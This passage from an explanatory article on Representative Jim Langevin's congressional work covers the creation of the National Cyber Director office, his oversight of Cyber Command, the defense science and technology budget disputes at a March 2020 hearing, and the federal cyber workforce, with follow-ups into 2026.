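
Langevin worked on the proposal in three roles. As a commissioner, he helped develop it with people who had different concerns. Suzanne Spaulding, a former Homeland Security official, wanted the director to have insight into all US cyber operations. Frank Cilluffo focused on setting the right limits on the office's authority, and Samantha Ravich was skeptical at first.

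Langevin sponsored H.R. 7331, the National Cyber Director Act, to carry out the recommendation. Carolyn Maloney, the New York Democrat who chaired the House Oversight Committee, was an original cosponsor and held a hearing on the bill. The Rules Committee then allowed a floor vote on adding the bill's text to the fiscal 2021 NDAA, and the House adopted the amendment.

The chairmanship helped him more once the House had passed its bill. At an IETC hearing in July 2020, he let his fellow commissioners argue for creating the director position. During conference with the Senate, Josh Stiefel, IETC's lead staff member for cyber issues, negotiated over the position and the commission's other recommendations. Langevin said the bill "never would have gotten done" without Stiefel.

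The Senate's version of the NDAA called only for an "independent assessment" of whether the National Cyber Director position was feasible, according to The Hill's *Defense policy bill would create new cyber czar position*. Rounds led negotiations on the provision for the Senate. Langevin said Rounds asked tough questions, requested more information, and then strengthened the proposal and helped push it through. John Katko, a New York Republican, argued for it in conversations with the White House. Langevin gave King the most credit for persuading the Senate to accept a strong version.

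Section 1752 of the fiscal 2021 NDAA created the office, and the bill became law when Congress overrode Trump's veto. Langevin had suggested three candidates for director, including Chris Inglis, a former deputy director of the National Security Agency who had served on the commission. Biden nominated Inglis, and the Senate confirmed him in June 2021.

### Powers, limits and objections

The National Cyber Director leads an office within the Executive Office of the President. Langevin described the director's three main jobs as advising the president on cybersecurity policy, developing the national cyber strategy and overseeing how agencies carry it out, and coordinating the government's response to serious incidents. The Senate confirms the director, so Congress has someone it can question about cyber policy across the government. A future national security adviser cannot abolish the office,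 because Congress established it by law.

The director does not command cyber forces. Don Bacon, then an IETC member, had worried that giving the director authority over offensive operations would confuse the chain of command between Cyber Command, the defense secretary and the president. King told him at the July hearing that the director would be accountable for coordination but "would not have an operational role".

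Philip Reitinger, a former Homeland Security official, raised nearly the opposite objection, that the House text gave the director no explicit authority over the military's offensive operations. The office would then concentrate on defense, where it could take influence from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that protects federal networks and helps companies defend theirs. Nextgov/FCW's *Solarium commissioners focus on cyber director, better attribution* reported both objections.

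King's answer dealt with Bacon's concern better than with Reitinger's. Congress did strengthen CISA in the same law, letting it hunt for intruders on federal networks without warning the agencies that ran them and issue subpoenas to identify the owners of vulnerable systems. But these powers did not settle how much influence CISA would have beside a new White House office.

Will Hurd, a Texas Republican, feared that agencies would take less responsibility for cybersecurity once someone else was in charge, unless the director was willing to "crack the whip". King saw central responsibility as the main benefit and wanted Congress to have "one throat to choke" in the executive branch. His argument depends on the director having enough influence with the president to make other agencies listen, which Congress could not guarantee by law.

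### How many Solarium recommendations became law?

Published totals of Solarium measures in the fiscal 2021 NDAA differ because some are counts of recommendations and others are counts of provisions. On December 3, 2020, Senator Angus King's *Solarium Co-Chairs Welcome 26 Recommendations in 2021 National Defense Authorization Act* (2020) listed 26 provisions but called them recommendations. A month later, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission (2021) counted 27 provisions drawn from 25 recommendations.

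The December list omitted one provision, section 1711, which changed Cyber Command's purchasing authority. That provision came from the same recommendation as section 1746, a report on the command's resources. Four other provisions came from a single recommendation to strengthen CISA.

The provisions also varied greatly in importance. The commission's list includes the National Cyber Director, a plan for restarting the economy after a major disruption, and a national cyber exercise every two years, but also several studies, such as one on whether the Pentagon needs a cyber reserve force. Langevin said he and Gallagher had moved the director and 16 other Solarium provisions through the NDAA process. Congressional committees, members and staff contributed another 50 or so cyber provisions.

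### Overseeing Cyber Command

In his annual hearings on Cyber Command, Langevin generally supported a more active force but questioned whether it was ready. In March 2019 he said that "full operational capability", which the command's 133 teams had recently reached, should not be mistaken for readiness. He asked Nakasone how the command would keep teams from different military services trained. Nakasone said he had set a joint training standard for all of them and that outside evaluators now tested each team every year.

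Langevin also thought it was too early to separate the leadership of Cyber Command from that of the National Security Agency. One officer led both, and Langevin said the arrangement helped the military balance its operations against the need to gather intelligence.

By March 2020 he was asking whether the force was big enough. He told Rapuano and Nakasone that planners had designed it more than seven years earlier for a very different environment. He was also concerned that Trump's budget cut some defensive programs to pay for offensive ones. Nearly a month after receiving the budget, Congress was still waiting for the detailed cyber documents that the law required, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *The Fiscal Year 2021 Budget Request for U.S. Cyber Command* (2020).

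Langevin chaired the subcommittee while serving on the Solarium Commission. At the hearing, he said the commission had been studying the force's size and structure, and he thanked Rapuano for contributing to its work. Section 1706 of the fiscal 2021 NDAA then directed the Pentagon to assess whether the force had enough people and capabilities for its missions.

CITI took over this oversight in 2021. The last NDAA of Langevin's chairmanship, which Biden signed in December 2022, required an unclassified report on Cyber Command's election security work every two years through 2032. The Record reported that it also created an assistant secretary for cyber policy at the Pentagon, a position the administration had opposed. The argument over what a president must disclose continued under Biden, a Democrat, who raised constitutional concerns about some of the law's other provisions, including one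 on sharing cyber threat information and intelligence operations with Congress.

### The office and the recommendations in 2026

The National Cyber Director's office has survived a change of administration, as Langevin intended. In December 2025 it was overseeing plans to carry out Trump's new cyber strategy, which the White House released on March 6, 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) notes that each of the strategy's six pillars resembles earlier government policy.

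Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said the strategy lacked even a basic plan for achieving its goals. He suggested that the loss of cyber staff across the government might be partly responsible. The National Cyber Director can coordinate agencies' work but relies on their staff to do it.

In October 2025, the *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma, 2025) found that the government had fully implemented about 35 percent of the Solarium commission's original 82 recommendations, down from 48 percent a year earlier. Nearly a quarter of those previously considered complete had lost that status. The report came from the commission's successor project, whose executive director, Mark Montgomery, had also run the original commission.

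Another 34 percent were close to completion and 17 percent were on track. With the completed recommendations, these made up 86 percent of the total, down from 92 percent the year before, so most of the decline was in reforms that were no longer considered complete. Ma blamed cuts to cyber diplomacy and science programs, and a lack of stable leadership at CISA, the State Department and the Commerce Department.

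## Research money and the technical workforce

Langevin had less control over research funding than over any other part of his portfolio, because the appropriations committees made the final decision. He could still make Pentagon officials defend their budget in public, recommend more funding, and change the rules for hiring scientists and engineers.

### The three stages

The Pentagon sorts its research and development spending into eight categories, and the first three make up the science and technology budget. Sargent (2022), in *Department of Defense Research, Development, Test, and Evaluation (RDT&E)*, gives the official definitions:

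- **Basic research** (budget code 6.1) seeks fundamental knowledge, with no specific product in mind.
- **Applied research** (6.2) looks for ways to meet a recognized military need and tests whether they are feasible.
- **Advanced technology development** (6.3) turns the results into components and prototypes for field experiments or simulated tests.

To develop a clock accurate enough to keep military radios synchronized when an enemy has jammed GPS, physicists would first study how atoms behave. Engineers would then work out whether those atoms could keep time for a radio network, and a team would build a prototype and try it in the field. The later budget categories, which pay for finishing, testing and upgrading actual systems, are much larger. In fiscal 2022, these first three stages received 15.8 percent of the Pentagon's main research and development account.

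Basic research is especially easy to cut because a cut does little visible harm in the short term. The research takes a long time to produce anything tangible and may produce nothing. By contrast, an official who delays a new aircraft has to explain the delay to the pilots waiting for it. Universities do notice cuts to basic research, since they receive nearly half the money.

### The hearing of March 11, 2020

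Langevin called the Pentagon's senior research and acquisition officials before IETC to discuss the fiscal 2021 budget request. According to the transcript, the House Armed Services Committee's *Reviewing Department of Defense Science and Technology Strategy, Policy, and Programs* (2021), he objected at once that the department had asked for less science and technology money than the year before. He said that Congress had created the post of under secretary for research and engineering to look decades ahead, and that the country's strategy now centered on competition with other great powers, yet long-term research was almost always sacrificed to buy mature technology.

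Stefanik agreed, saying that Congress had added nearly $2.0 billion for fiscal 2020 to make up for a low budget request, and that the country could lose a generation of scientists and engineers in fields such as AI and aerospace if there were further cuts.

Langevin asked Under Secretary Michael Griffin, a former NASA administrator, how the Pentagon could "walk away from its commitment" to protect research. The Pentagon's planning guidance had historically called for the research budget to at least keep up with inflation, and by Langevin's count the request fell half a billion dollars short. Griffin denied that the department had walked away. He said he had argued for growth himself, but the overall defense budget was flat and there were "no bad programs" to cut. He said the Army's science and technology request had risen 6 percent, the Navy's had risen 1 percent, and the Air Force's had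 kept pace with inflation, while the Office of the Secretary of Defense had taken a 4 percent cut.

Langevin disagreed and turned to Will Roper, the Air Force's acquisition chief. Langevin said that by his figures, the Air Force had not kept pace with inflation, and its budgets for basic research and advanced technology development had each fallen by about 8 percent. Roper largely conceded the point. He said the Air Force was modernizing nuclear weapons and setting up the Space Force, and "the innovation voices did not win" when it had to balance the budget. He shared Langevin's concern that cutting basic research would erode the source of future technology.

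Roper also said that the Air Force had substantially increased its classified research, which the public totals leave out, and offered members a private briefing. That increase may have offset some of the cut, but nobody could check it in an open hearing. In a later written answer, he described an increase in advanced technology development, where Langevin had described a decrease, and neither man explained the difference.

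Bruce Jette, the Army's acquisition chief, gave a better defense of spending on later stages. The Army had raised its request for science and technology by about 5.5 percent and its request for the next stage, advanced components and prototypes, by a third. He said the Army had neglected the work of moving new technology out of the laboratory for 20 years, a problem that more basic research would not fix.

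Griffin gave the clearest example of how long-term work loses funding. Jim Cooper, a Tennessee Democrat, asked why the Missile Defense Agency's program to build more powerful lasers now had no money. Griffin said the program had been one of his personal missions, but "it is not going to put a weapon in the field next year". He said its budget was also large enough to pay for other things, "so, we cut it". He later gave a similar reason for canceling the Minerva Research Initiative, which paid for university social science on subjects such as great power competition.

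Langevin left the hearing partway through for the launch of the Solarium Commission's report, and Cooper was chairing by the time he asked his later questions.

### How much should the government fund itself?

Roper told the subcommittee that 80 percent of American research and development was now commercial. He said the Pentagon would lose to China if it could not work with the companies doing that research, however well it managed its own share.

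The Air Force had therefore changed how it used the Small Business Innovation Research program. Companies had traditionally submitted proposals on topics that military experts wrote. Under the new approach, the Air Force also gave small companies about $50,000 to find a military use for technology they already had. Roper said the Air Force had signed over 1,000 contracts in a year with 700 companies, 350 of them new to government work.

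Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, worried that the changes departed from the intent of the law that created the program. Roper promised to keep the old route for companies specializing in defense. His figures showed that more companies were taking part, but not whether the military had gained anything it could use. He also acknowledged that some research, such as work on hypersonic weapons, would never come from industry in time, so his argument still left a need for the budget Langevin was defending.

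### What Congress added

Congress gave the Pentagon more science and technology money than it requested in every year of Langevin's chairmanship. The figures below, rounded to the nearest $100 million, come from successive editions of the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding*.

| Fiscal year | Requested (billions) | Appropriated (billions) | Appropriated above request |
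|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $14.1 | $16.1 | 14% |
| 2021 | $14.1 | $16.8 | 20% |
| 2022 | $14.7 | $18.8 | 28% |
| 2023 | $16.5 | $22.4 | 36% |

The fiscal 2020 appropriation is a later revision of the $16.15 billion that the Congressional Research Service first published.

Assuming prices rose by 2 percent, the Pentagon needed about $16.38 billion in fiscal 2021 to buy what $16.06 billion had bought the year before. It requested $14.07 billion, a cut of 12 percent before adjusting for inflation and 14 percent after. Congress appropriated $16.82 billion, an increase of about 5 percent before the adjustment but less than 3 percent after.

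Langevin based his half-billion-dollar shortfall on a different comparison, between one year's request and the next. The request had fallen by only $64 million, and adjusting for 2 percent inflation would bring the shortfall to about $350 million. His figure implies that costs rose by about 3 percent. He may have used a higher rate to account for the rising pay of scientists and engineers.

The choice of baseline could also help the Pentagon defend its budget requests. In 2021, the Biden administration proposed cutting science and technology funding by 13 percent from the level Congress had just approved. The Army would have lost the most, a third of its science and technology money. According to Ambrose, who covers science policy at the American Institute of Physics, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin answered questions about the cut by noting that the request was higher than the previous year's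 request.

Langevin's broader claim that the budget had been "effectively shrinking for the past decade" needs more qualification. Sargent found that funding fell by 28 percent after inflation between fiscal 2005 and 2013, then grew by 43 percent through fiscal 2022, so it had been recovering for several years by the time of the hearing. The claim is more accurate if Langevin meant the budget's share of research and development funding, which dropped from 18.8 percent in fiscal 2015 to 15.2 percent in fiscal 2020 as spending on later stages grew faster.

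Relying on Congress to restore the money has its own drawbacks. The fiscal 2021 request left out a program for states that receive little defense research funding, the American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported. Congress had added $12 million for the program in each of the previous two years. Officials can leave out a popular program, spend the money elsewhere and expect Congress to restore the funding. Meanwhile, laboratory directors have to plan the year's hiring without knowing whether Congress will restore it.

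### What authorization could change

The table shows appropriations, so Langevin's mark alone cannot account for the increases. In fiscal 2022, the Pentagon requested $112.0 billion for all research and development, and the NDAA authorized $117.7 billion. Appropriators then provided $119.3 billion, including some emergency money related to Ukraine.

One of the largest increases in that NDAA was $315 million for information and communications technology, partly to carry out the AI Commission's recommendations. The increase was only a recommendation to the appropriators.

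Authorization affected the workforce more directly than it affected research money. An NDAA can let the Pentagon hire people without the usual competition, pay them more than the normal federal scale, or create scholarships, although the salaries and scholarships still need funding.

At the March 2020 hearing, Roper said one special hiring authority let the Air Force pay certain experts up to about $318,000. The Air Force had filled seven of the 10 positions it was allowed, and he asked Congress to extend the authority before it expired. James Geurts, the Navy's acquisition chief, thought the Pentagon already had enough special hiring authorities and needed to use them more widely. If he was right, adding more would not help much until hiring staff learned how they worked.

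Other members asked whom the Pentagon was hiring and whether it knew what skills it already had. Chrissy Houlahan wanted figures on women and people of color in technical jobs, following up on a provision in the fiscal 2020 NDAA on diversifying the research workforce. Geurts said women made up 43 percent of the Navy's high school summer hires but only 32 percent of its college hires. Michael Waltz, a Florida Republican and National Guard officer, said the Guard and Reserve could not easily search their records for members with civilian technical skills, so a data scientist might spend every training weekend as a military policeman.

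### The cyber workforce

Langevin worked on the shortage of cyber workers across the federal government through the Solarium Commission, which released a white paper on the subject in September 2020. José-Marie Griffiths hosted the release event, which linked the commission's work on talent with the AI Commission's. According to the paper, more than one in three public-sector cyber jobs were vacant. It recommended a five-part strategy of organizing, recruiting, developing and retaining the federal cyber workforce, and expanding the supply of qualified workers outside government.

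The paper covered civilian agencies that IETC did not oversee, so Langevin's chairmanship helped him most with the Pentagon's share of the problem. Several measures became law in the fiscal 2023 NDAA, the last of his chairmanship:

- **Scholarships.** Congress authorized the Cyber and Digital Service Academy scholarships. The department later gave its existing cyber scholarship program the name DoD Cyber Service Academy.
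- **Navy careers.** Congress required the Navy to create dedicated cyber specialties for officers and enlisted sailors. Previously, many of its cyber operators had belonged to a broader intelligence field and could rotate into other work.
- **Recruiting and training.** The Pentagon had to study how the military services supply people to Cyber Command, and whether to change that system.

These measures went further on careers than the AI workforce provisions from two years earlier, at least for the Navy. They are hard to credit to Langevin alone because the Senate had its own proposals.

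### Keeping foreign researchers

Langevin and Stefanik also wanted to keep foreign scientists who were already helping the United States in the country. Their National Security Innovation Pathway Act, introduced in 2020, would have offered permanent residence to researchers whose work was important to national security, starting with 10 people a year. It did not become law. The House Judiciary Committee had jurisdiction over immigration, so Langevin could not move the bill through his own subcommittee.

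The bill was very small, but it touched on a dispute that had taken up much of the March 2020 hearing. Griffin shared Langevin's view that open universities were an American advantage. He said that immigrants had won 38 percent of American Nobel Prizes since 2000, and that the United States should pursue spies and thieves without giving up the openness that had made it strong.

Stefanik supported skilled immigration but pressed him on who was doing the Pentagon's research. She cited the chair of Harvard's chemistry department, who had received defense funding and, she said, passed information to China. In 2021, a jury convicted the chemist, Charles Lieber, of lying to the government about his Chinese ties and of tax offenses. Prosecutors did not charge him with espionage.

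Waltz wanted to deny defense research money to institutions that employed professors in China's talent recruitment programs. He argued that Chinese law required students and professors to give the government whatever it asked for, and that the government could threaten their families if they refused. Griffin called the programs "highly suspect" but would not endorse a general ban.

Jette also objected that an Army-funded research center he visited at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was paying for twice as many Chinese students as American ones. The university told him that discrimination law prevented it from excluding them. Basic research is usually published anyway, but Jette said that reading a paper was very different from having done the work, because the researcher learns things the paper leaves out.

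This is a serious argument for vetting people before they join a sensitive project. It also supports the Langevin–Stefanik bill, because a researcher who leaves the country takes that unpublished knowledge with them. Permanent residence would not remove the pressure on relatives in China that Waltz described, but with 10 people a year, officials could have examined each case closely.

Nobody at the hearing could say how common the problem was. Rick Larsen, a Washington Democrat, asked for an objective analysis of the Pentagon's efforts to protect research. Griffin later answered that no analysis had been completed, but that he could share preliminary results in a classified setting. Members were relying largely on individual cases as they weighed broad restrictions on universities.

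### After Langevin

The budget pattern continued after Langevin left Congress. For fiscal 2024, the Biden administration requested $17.8 billion for science and technology, 20.5 percent less than Congress had provided the year before. The Army again faced the deepest cut, at 42 percent, and basic research would have lost 15 percent. The request was still larger than any Langevin had considered as chair.

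The Navy created its new cyber specialties in 2023. In November 2025 the Pentagon announced a new system for building its cyber forces, which gave Cyber Command more influence over how the services recruit, train and assign specialists. The system also included a new organization to manage talent.

Civilian recruiting has gone less well. CyberCorps, the government's main cyber scholarship program outside the Pentagon, also requires its graduates to work in public service. After the Trump administration froze federal hiring in January 2025, many graduates struggled to find qualifying jobs. Those who can't find one may have to repay their scholarships as loans.
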